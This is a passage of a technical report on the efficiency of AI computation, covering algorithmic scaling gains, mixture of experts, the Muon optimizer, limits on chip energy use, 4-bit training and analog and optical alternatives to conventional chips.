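| sinusoidal markers for each token's position | rotary markers | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17× |
| layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | 1.09× |
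| older step-size schedules | cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

The savings from individual improvements don't multiply when the improvements are combined. When the team reversed the Transformer's architectural improvements and its schedule together, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, whereas multiplying the individual losses would give 3.55-fold. They compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

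They also compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including generous estimates from other studies of the gains from mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total came to about 76-fold. That is far below the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024.

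Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. They trained both designs in many sizes and fitted

L − 1.9 = A/C^α

where 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible loss. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so the Transformer's lead widens as runs grow. By these fits, every tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, an LSTM would need about 3,360 times as much compute as the newer model. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla split between model size and data for 3.7, and all other changes for 2.6. The combined saving amounts to 2.1-fold a year and leaves a further factor of 6.5 unexplained.

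If these results are right, some measured progress needs no new ideas. The newest models look more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM because developers train larger ones, but they may show no progress when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Slower growth in compute would then also slow algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of the results, puts the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, but at only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

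The main objection is that the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer tested had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by a factor of 65,000. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction changes the 3,360 to anything from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites. LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs.

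Epoch AI objects that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on larger runs do. Patel and Han's experiments support that explanation. In their largest runs, six years of improvements to text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while improvements to model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains also overlap, since their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years, and multiplying the two would give 44-fold. But careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text too, so the share of gains that comes from data could be smaller at the frontier.

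The experiments provide good evidence that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs within the range tested, but the exact share of progress due to scale is much less certain.

### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary Transformer, feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces these layers with experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. A developer can therefore keep adding experts while the compute per token stays nearly the same, as *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* explains.

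An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router sends it even more, until most of the others go unused. Developers counter this by penalising uneven loads or adjusting the router's scores for underused experts.

Smaller experts also help. A layer with 16 experts that uses two per token has 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four smaller ones and using eight of the resulting 64 takes the same compute but allows about 4.4 billion combinations, so the model can match its calculations more closely to each token.

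Estimates of how much compute mixture-of-experts models save vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues used older comparisons to estimate a saving of at most twofold at any scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the saving grows as the compute budget grows and as the share of active experts shrinks. It predicts a saving of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP when 3.1% of the experts are active. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about the same share of its parameters for each token. The researchers tested their formula by fitting it to configurations that saved less than sixfold, and it accurately predicted the savings of configurations that saved more. Forethought cites another study that reports a twentyfold saving at only 10²⁰ FLOP.

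*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* describes contrary evidence from a 2022 study, in which the benefit of routing shrank as models grew. The result may differ because that study kept the amount of training text fixed, and a larger model needs more text to make full use of its extra parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also identifies conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

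A saving in computation of at least twofold seems well supported, and a sevenfold saving is plausible for very sparse models. At the recent growth rate, a sevenfold saving equals more than a year of growth in training compute, but it doesn't reduce memory use.

### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. AdamW, long the standard choice, tracks each parameter's recent gradients and divides the parameter's step by their typical size. It treats the parameters as one long list. Most of them, however, belong to matrices, the tables of numbers that transform signals inside the model, and the optimizer Muon uses that structure.

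Any change to a matrix is a sum of simpler changes, each with its own direction and strength. A few of these are usually much stronger than the rest, so they make up most of an ordinary training step. Muon makes all the strengths nearly equal, which gives weaker patterns in the text more influence on what the model learns.

Calculating the strengths directly would be slow. Muon instead repeats a short series of matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. With the settings in *Muon* (2025), each round changes a strength s to

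3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, strengths of 1 and 0.01 have both become about 0.70. A separate Adam optimizer updates the parameters that Muon doesn't handle, as *AdaMuon* (2025) describes.

*Muon* reports that the Muon optimizer needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, and that this share fell slightly as models grew. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found a smaller saving of 1.55-fold for Muon, and a twofold saving for a modified version that controls the size and direction of the weights separately.

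The least favorable evidence comes from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which tuned the competing optimizers carefully. The advantage of methods like Muon over AdamW fell from 1.4-fold for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion. The fitted curves predict that AdamW will be slightly better at 7 billion, but this is weak evidence because the predicted difference in loss, about 0.002, is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon).

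Running time can also cancel the saving. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon did better in every comparison with equal data, but that AdamW reached good results sooner on the two small language models tested. The Muon calculation took up more than half the training time. The calculation should matter less in large runs. For a square matrix of width m and a batch of B tokens, five rounds of it take about 5m/B times as much compute as the rest of the training step. With Chinchilla's width of 8,192 and batches of 3 million tokens, that is 1.4%.

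Comparisons between algorithms can overstate savings when each algorithm isn't tuned separately. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a new way of setting weight decay in Muon against the usual one. The new version's saving was 1.52-fold when both used the same settings, but only 1.03-fold when each was tuned separately. The remaining advantage grew with model size, though the largest model tested had only 15 million active parameters.

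Some gains survive better tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested Canon layers, small additions that mix each token's representation with those of its neighbors. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, a model with these layers reached an ordinary model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The ordinary model's step size was tuned separately, and the saving showed no sign of shrinking across three model sizes.

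Developers of large models evidently think Muon is worth using. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Muon probably reduces the computation needed by a factor of between 1.1 and 2, though the developers' choice to use it doesn't show how large the saving is.

### Could a discovery change the exponent?

A method can improve a scaling law by lowering the constant A or by raising the exponent α. A lower constant saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while a higher exponent saves more as runs grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method has an exponent of 0.05. One new method keeps that exponent and saves fivefold. Another has an exponent of 0.06 and only equals the old method at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Its saving is then (C/10¹⁹)^0.2:

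| Training compute | Saving from a better constant | Saving from a better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 5× | none |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5× | 10× |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | 5× | 100× |

A team that tested both methods at 10¹⁹ FLOP would choose the one with the fivefold saving over the one that is far better at the largest scales.

Most known improvements seem to affect only the constant. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* measured an exponent of about 0.05 for all three optimizers it compared. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.089 for an early Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one.

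Several theories hold that the scaling exponent depends mainly on the data. One assumes that the right prediction varies smoothly with d independent features of the text. A model with N parameters can then divide the space of those features into roughly N cells, and the width of a cell shrinks as 1/N^(1/d). Halving the width takes four times as many cells when d is 2, but 1,024 times as many when d is 10. On this view, exponents are small because text varies in so many ways.

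Another theory treats language as a long list of separate patterns, from very common to very rare. A model learns the common ones first, so each new pattern helps less often. If the frequency of the k-th pattern is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains after the model has learned n patterns is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. With α = 0.35, close to the re-fitted Chinchilla exponents, the model must learn about seven times as many patterns to halve the remaining loss.

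Both theories suggest that a better optimizer will rarely change the exponent. But they describe particular kinds of learner and don't rule out a better one. A design that ignored irrelevant variation in the text would have fewer features to map, and the LSTM comparison suggests that architecture can matter in this way. Choosing better data could matter even more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a result in which the loss falls exponentially, faster than any power law, if a developer can identify the most useful examples well enough. Nobody has shown that this is possible for all the text on the web.

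Because text is partly unpredictable, a model's loss can't fall below a certain level, but no known theory gives a useful lower limit on the compute needed to approach that level. Researchers keep finding ways to reduce compute by a constant factor, so more such savings are likely. A better scaling exponent would save much more compute at the scale of future runs, but the move from LSTMs to Transformers is the only well-measured example in language models so far, and it was measured only in very small models.

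## How much less energy could conventional chips use?

An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts while performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules). Lowering that figure would allow larger training runs with the same supply of electricity. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that ordinary silicon chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 before they reach physical limits. Most of the gains since the H100 have come from storing numbers in fewer bits, which can't continue for much longer.

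### Where the energy goes

A transistor is a switch that a voltage opens or closes. Billions of them pass signals to one another along tiny wires. To send a 1, the chip charges a wire to the supply voltage, and to send a 0 it lets the charge drain away. Each round of charging and draining turns CV² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance of the wire and the transistors connected to it, meaning how much charge they take per volt.

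Wires probably use more energy than the transistors they connect. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study that put the wires' share at about half. Transistors have shrunk a lot since then, while a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did in 2007. Moving data over long distances takes more energy than computing with it. A 16-bit operation itself takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5. At that rate, reading a 16-bit number takes more than 100 times as much energy as the H100's average operation, so a chip has to use each number it fetches many times.

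Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected leakage to become the largest use of power. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were the older flat kind, which leaked about 10 billionths of an ampere each, they would waste about 520 watts. Chipmakers avoided this by switching to FinFETs, in which the gate (the part that turns the transistor on and off) covers three sides of the channel that carries the current. One measurement of FinFETs implies that leakage wastes only about 0.01 watts across the whole chip.

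### Why voltages stopped falling

For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors. The energy each switch takes is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Halving every length halves the capacitance, which halves the energy if the voltage stays the same. Halving the voltage as well cuts the energy to an eighth of the original. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that.

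The voltage stopped falling because a transistor doesn't turn off sharply. At room temperature, the current falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the gate. Heat sets this limit by giving some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change it. A swing of 300 millivolts can reduce the current 100,000-fold, but a swing of 60 millivolts would leave billions of transistors each leaking at least a tenth of their full current.

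Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off. Simulated circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, but by another estimate, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts to run fast enough. Running at 0.2 volts would reduce the energy per switch 12-fold, while running at 0.5 volts would only halve it.

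### The distance to Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026, *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*). An operation on the H100 takes 240 million times this minimum energy.

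But one operation erases many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and that a 16-bit circuit needs 16 times as many, or about 4,800. If a tenth of them switch during each multiplication, about 480 transistors switch per operation.

The switches also have to be reliable. In the simplest model, heat flips a stored bit with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds it in place. If the barrier equals Landauer's limit, this probability is one half, so the bit stores nothing. The H100's transistors go through about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so together they have 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances of an error each second. Keeping errors to about one a second takes a barrier of 46kT, or 67 times Landauer's limit.

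Together, these corrections raise the minimum energy for a 16-bit multiplication to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The H100 uses about 7,600 times that much, compared with 240 million times the uncorrected minimum.

That figure leaves out the energy used by wires and control circuits, and the extra energy needed to run fast. Ordinary chips drain charge quickly, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat. Reversible circuits would recover some of it, but they are a different kind of machine. Takahashi and Hayashi regard limits of this kind as conceptual yardsticks, far beyond what current hardware can do.

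### An estimate for ordinary silicon

Ho and colleagues estimated the energy of one operation as

E = Q × n + c × L × n × V²

The first term covers the transistors and the second the wires. Q is the heat from one switch, n is the number of transistors that switch, c is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. They chose a range for each quantity in the best chip that ordinary silicon technology could produce:

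| Quantity | Best possible chip | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | no direct figure |
| Capacitance per centimetre of wire | 0.2 to 2 picofarads | about 2 picofarads |
| Wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | about 240 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | about 0.7 volts |

They then drew values at random from these ranges, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way is a factor of about five, so the room for improvement could plausibly be anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

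The estimate may be optimistic, because its wire lengths cover mainly the arithmetic circuits, while the H100 also uses some of its 700 watts to move data around the rest of the chip. Much of the possible saving also depends on improvements that the industry hasn't planned. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage falls to 0.6 volts and the capacitance of wires stays the same. Those changes would reduce the energy used in each wire by a factor of only about 1.7.

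Even the full 207-fold gain would offset just over three years of fivefold annual growth in training compute.

### New transistors and materials

The successor to the FinFET is the nanosheet transistor, whose gate completely surrounds the channel and so turns it off better. Samsung began mass production in 2022 and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2025, so the remaining work is building factories and improving yields. AI chips have been slower to adopt it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which still uses FinFETs.

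Chipmakers have also built test devices with one transistor stacked on top of another. This design could shorten the wires between transistors, but it isn't yet in commercial production.

Other research replaces the silicon in the channel. In very short transistors, the channel has to be very thin or the gate loses control of it. Silicon conducts poorly when it is only a few atoms thick, but materials such as molybdenum disulfide form sheets a single molecule thick that still conduct well. Researchers have made working circuits from these sheets, but still have difficulty growing large ones without defects and connecting them to metal wires with low resistance.

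None of these changes gets around the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current. Some experimental transistors do, either by letting electrons tunnel through the barrier or by adding a ferroelectric layer that amplifies the effect of the gate voltage. A transistor that needed only 30 millivolts for the same change could in principle run at half the voltage and use a quarter of the energy. This would take a research advance, because it has mostly been difficult to build such devices with both a sharp turn-off and enough current for a fast chip.

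Lowering the voltage would help more than reducing the energy used by the transistors alone, because it also saves energy in the wires. At the middle of the ranges in Ho and colleagues' model, the transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so even transistors that used no energy would only double the chip's efficiency.

### What recent chips have gained

Epoch AI found that the chips used for AI training became 1.28 times as efficient each year between 2010 and 2024. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives a rate of 1.4 times for the leading chips. Rubin arrived about four years after the H100, so it should be 2.7 times as efficient by the first trend and 3.8 times by the second.

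Nvidia rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits and 35 × 10¹⁵ at 4 bits. Its power draw is less certain. AgentWiki's *nvidia vera rubin*, an unofficial source, gives 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's equivalent figure for the H100 is 1.7 kilowatts.

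| Number format | Rubin's gain over the H100 per watt of chip power | Gain per watt of data-centre power |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.2× to 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 8-bit | 2.7× to 3.4× | 6× |

Measured by chip power, Rubin has fallen well behind the trend at 16 bits and roughly kept up at 8 bits. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) supports the 8-bit figure with estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which show gains of 47% and 83% over the last two generations, or 2.7-fold in total. The data-centre gains are larger partly because of better power management. Nvidia expects this to let data centres run up to 40% more chips on the same power supply, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

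At 4 bits, Rubin performs 11 to 14 times as many operations per joule of chip energy as the H100 does at 16 bits. The narrower format accounts for a factor of almost 9 (35 divided by 4), and better chips account for the rest.

Ho and colleagues estimate a physical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which is 240 to 310 times what Rubin achieves. This gap is larger than the 207-fold gap they calculated for the H100, because going from 16 to 4 bits has cut the energy per operation in real chips by less than the factor of 16 they assumed.

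For its electricity ceiling, Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that training would be eight times as energy-efficient by 2030 as on H100s, with a fourfold gain from better chips and a twofold gain from 8-bit numbers. Rubin at 8 bits already offers 12 times the H100's peak computation at 16 bits per watt of data-centre power, or between 8 and 9 times without the power management. On paper, the industry has reached the expected gain about four years early.

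### How a 4-bit number works

Representing numbers with fewer bits saves energy in two ways. A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit number, and moving it takes a quarter of the wire charging. The saving in multiplication is larger, because the circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. Two 16-bit whole numbers require 256 of these one-bit products, and two 4-bit ones require 16.

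Four bits can represent very few values. In the usual format, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. A model's parameters and gradients are often much smaller than 0.25, so almost all of them would round to zero.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, avoids this. Each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, chosen so that dividing by it turns the largest number in the group into 6. If the largest is 0.012, the factor is 0.002. A value of 0.0031 then becomes 1.55, which the chip stores as 1.5 and reads back as 0.0030. A second, 32-bit factor scales the whole table.

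One unusually large number can still make small numbers in its group round to zero. If the largest were 0.6, the factor would be 0.1, and 0.012 would be lost. The training program therefore mixes some of the numbers before rounding them. It adds and subtracts them in a fixed pattern that spreads out large values, so that 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, for example. Applying the same mixing to both sides of a multiplication leaves the result unchanged.

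Rounding also causes errors that add up over many steps. A gradient of 2.2 would always become 2, so the model would learn slightly too little from it. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it to 2 with 80% probability and to 3 with 20% probability, so the average is still 2.2.

These techniques still aren't enough for every part of a model. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, at higher precision, and it stores the main copy of the parameters in 32 bits. This limits the savings. The most recent Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin, run 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, but if 15% of the work stays at 16 bits, the work as a whole runs only about 3.4 times as fast.

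### What 4-bit training has shown

Training in 8 bits is already common, and Nvidia used it as the baseline for its first long 4-bit run. The largest 4-bit run so far is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) each compared several techniques for 4-bit training.

| Work | Parameters | Training tokens | Baseline | Extra loss at 4 bits |
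|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
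| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit | 0.87% to 6.53% |

These losses may be larger than they look. Under the re-fitted scaling law, a training run the size of GPT-4 would need about 1.7 times the compute to make up for an extra 0.4%, and about 3.4 times to make up for an extra 1%, which would cancel the whole speed-up.

In practice the damage seems milder. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62% for the 8-bit version, though it scored about three points lower on programming. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training also removed much of the extra loss. The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion.

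The result for Nemotron 3 Ultra is harder to interpret, because Nvidia didn't train a second copy entirely at 16 bits. Instead, it took copies of the model from three points during training, trained each for another 74 billion tokens at 16 bits, and compared the losses. A model trained at 16 bits from the start might have been further ahead.

The Ultra run also broke down twice. The first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, came after Nvidia reduced the precision with which it added up gradients for the output layer from 32 bits to 16, and reversing the change fixed the problem. The second, at about 16 trillion tokens, has no known cause. Continuing the run at 16 bits didn't prevent it, so 4-bit arithmetic at that point didn't cause it, although earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Nvidia avoided it by going back to an earlier version of the model, reducing the step size sooner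 and ending the run at 20 trillion tokens.

Small experiments can easily miss such problems. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model, training became unstable only after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 4-bit run of 25 trillion tokens in which the share of parameters with gradients of exactly zero slowly rose to 7%. In a shorter comparison on a smaller model, about three times as many gradients were zero at 4 bits as at 16.

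Inference is easier to run at low precision than training, because errors don't build up in the parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the Super model scored 51.30% at 4 bits and 51.78% at 16 bits on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test.

### Why the savings run out

After moving from 16 bits to 4, a developer can halve the format only twice more before reaching a single bit. The scale factors also reduce the savings. In NVFP4 they add half a bit to each number, so the move from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage to 4.5 bits per number, or about 3.6-fold. With the same scale factors, going from 4 bits to 1 would cut storage from 4.5 bits to 1.5, at most another threefold saving.

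Accuracy would also suffer, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Giving smaller groups of numbers their own scale factors would help, but would reduce the energy saving further. Chips also add up the results of 4-bit multiplications at higher precision, so shrinking the inputs doesn't reduce the energy used for this addition.

Nvidia is already looking for other ways to save energy. According to ServeTheHome, its Rubin chips can skip numbers close to zero during inference, keeping two of every four values. This can at most halve the number of multiplications.

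## Could another kind of computer replace conventional chips?

Each main alternative to conventional chips avoids a particular loss, such as the energy used to fetch data from memory, charge wires or overpower random noise. Some have run small neural networks, mostly to recognise or generate tiny images. Their developers report savings from a few-fold to 100 billion-fold, but the largest figures come from calculations and simulations.

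### Multiplying inside the memory

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a list of inputs by a table of parameters, or weights, and adding up the products. A conventional chip has to fetch the weights from memory first. Analog in-memory computing leaves them in memory and does the arithmetic there with electric currents.

The memory is a grid of wires with a small component at each crossing. The component's conductance, or how easily current passes through it, represents a weight, and the voltage on a row represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through the component is the voltage times the conductance, so it represents the input times the weight. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents entering a column wire add up, so the column's total current represents the sum of these products. Suppose two rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and their components on one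 column have conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens. The currents are 0.3 and 0.8 microamperes, so the column carries 1.1 microamperes. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 512 by 256 weights does 131,072 multiplications in one step.

*3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that IBM and Micron built by bonding a logic chip to flash memory. It holds 24 million weights, and the part that does the multiplications, including its converters, performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule. The team loaded the chip with an 11-million-weight network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The chip got 95.96% right, compared with 96.39% for the same network in software. With 100 categories the gap was wider, at 76.57% compared with 79.80%. Ordinary software handled the steps between the multiplications, so the energy figure doesn't cover the whole network.

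An H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Nvidia's ratings for Rubin imply 8 to 10 trillion at 8 bits, so the analog chip isn't ahead on peak efficiency. It has an advantage when a chip uses each weight only once. Fetching a 4-bit weight from external memory takes about 20 picojoules, while the analog chip uses about 0.5 picojoules to multiply by the weight and add the result. But a conventional chip that serves 100 users at once can fetch the weight once for all of them, which reduces the energy for fetching to 0.2 picojoules per user.

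The chip's main advance is density. It fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, about 12 times as many as the densest earlier chip in the team's comparison. At that density, a model with 400 billion parameters would still need about 80,000 square millimetres, or roughly a hundred chips the size of an H100.

Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small language model from 2019, on an analog chip. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could generate a token for 0.3 millijoules, not counting the energy used for conversion. At the efficiency measured for the IBM and Micron chip, which includes conversion, the same multiplications would take 3.3 millijoules.

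The flash design is also poorly suited to training. The chip changes its weights by erasing a block of memory and then setting the components one by one. A training run changes the weights up to a million times, but flash memory typically wears out after thousands of erasures.

### The cost of noise

Analog results are never exact. The components' conductances differ slightly from the intended values, voltage falls along the wires, and heat adds random fluctuations. In the IBM and Micron chip, the typical error was 4.1% of the largest output, roughly the error a digital chip would have if it stored the weights in 3 bits.

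In an analog computer, each extra bit of precision takes about four times the energy, because halving a random error requires averaging four readings. Going from 4 bits to 8 would take 256 times as much energy, compared with only about four times as much in a digital multiplier. Analog computing therefore has its best chance at low precision, but digital chips have also just become much more efficient there. Training is harder for analog computers than inference because noise can drown out small gradients.

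IEEE Spectrum reports that analog AI schemes have so far done little to reduce AI's energy use. The company EnCharge AI is trying to reduce errors in analog computing by adding up electric charge instead of current. The charge depends mainly on the dimensions of small capacitors, which factories can control well.

### Multiplying with light

Light can multiply through interference. When two light waves meet, their heights add where they are in step and cancel where they are out of step. A beam splitter that receives waves of height a and b produces one wave of height (a + b)/√2 and another of height (a − b)/√2. A detector measures a wave's power, which is proportional to its height squared. Subtracting one detector's reading from the other gives

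(a + b)²/2 − (a − b)²/2 = 2ab

If two light waves have heights of 3 and 2, the detectors read 12.5 and 0.5. The difference is 12, which is twice the product of the heights. If many pairs of waves reach the same detectors, their products add up. Other designs store the weights as settings that control how much light each path lets through.

The light crosses the chip without charging any wires, so the multiplication itself can take very little energy. But the numbers start and finish as electrical signals. The machine needs a laser, modulators to put the inputs onto the light, and converters to turn the detectors' currents back into digital numbers. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, warns that modulators, data access and conversion can dominate the whole system's energy use. In the image-recognition design in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), the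 analog-to-digital converters use the most energy, even though light does most of the calculation.

Some published comparisons look doubtful. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates that its image network uses 36.5 picojoules per multiplication and addition, and claims this is 220 to 330 times less than Nvidia chips use. But an Nvidia H100 at full load needs about 1.4 picojoules for the same work, so the optical chip would use about 26 times more. A network this small would leave most of an H100 idle, which may account for some of the discrepancy. The estimate also includes only the 10.8 watts used by the optical chip, while the whole system needs about 14.1 watts.

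Optical components are also large, because the light they use typically has a wavelength of more than a micrometre, and better manufacturing can't shrink that wavelength much. *Green Light* (2026) lists an analog detector measuring 180 by 66 micrometres. The IBM and Micron chip fits more than 50,000 weights into the same area.

Conversion is easier to improve. The photonics review describes small analog memories that hold each modulator's setting, so that one row of converters can load a whole table of weights. A 1,000-by-1,000 table then needs a thousand converters instead of a million. These memories help most when the weights stay fixed. In a transformer's attention, both numbers being multiplied change with the text, and *MDTransformer* (2026) notes that most optical accelerators have targeted image networks instead.

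### How a tenfold saving shrinks

Suppose a conventional chip spends 30% of its energy on multiplication, 50% on moving data and 20% on everything else. These shares are invented, and real ones vary with the task. An optical chip cuts the energy for multiplication tenfold, but it needs converters and still has to fetch its weights. An in-memory chip also avoids most of the fetching.

| Energy used | Conventional | Optical | In-memory |
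|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Conversion | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moving data | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 53 |
| Overall saving | | 1.2× | 1.9× |

Even if multiplication and conversion took no energy at all, the optical chip would save only 1.4-fold.

The benefit of more efficient multiplication depends on what the model is doing. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) explains that when a language model reads a prompt, arithmetic is usually the limit, so more efficient multiplication helps the whole system. When the model generates an answer, moving weights and other memory operations reduce the benefit. Serving many users together makes arithmetic more of a limit again.

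*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) simulates a physical image generator that would use 5.9 microjoules per picture if an in-memory chip did the final decoding step. If a GPU did that step instead, the energy would rise to the scale of millijoules, hundreds of times as much.

### Spiking chips

A unit in a spiking chip adds up incoming pulses and sends out a pulse when the total passes a threshold, much as a brain cell does. The chip adds a weight when a pulse arrives and otherwise does nothing, so it avoids both multiplication and work on inactive units. IBM's TrueNorth, which *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) cites, had a million such units and used 65 milliwatts.

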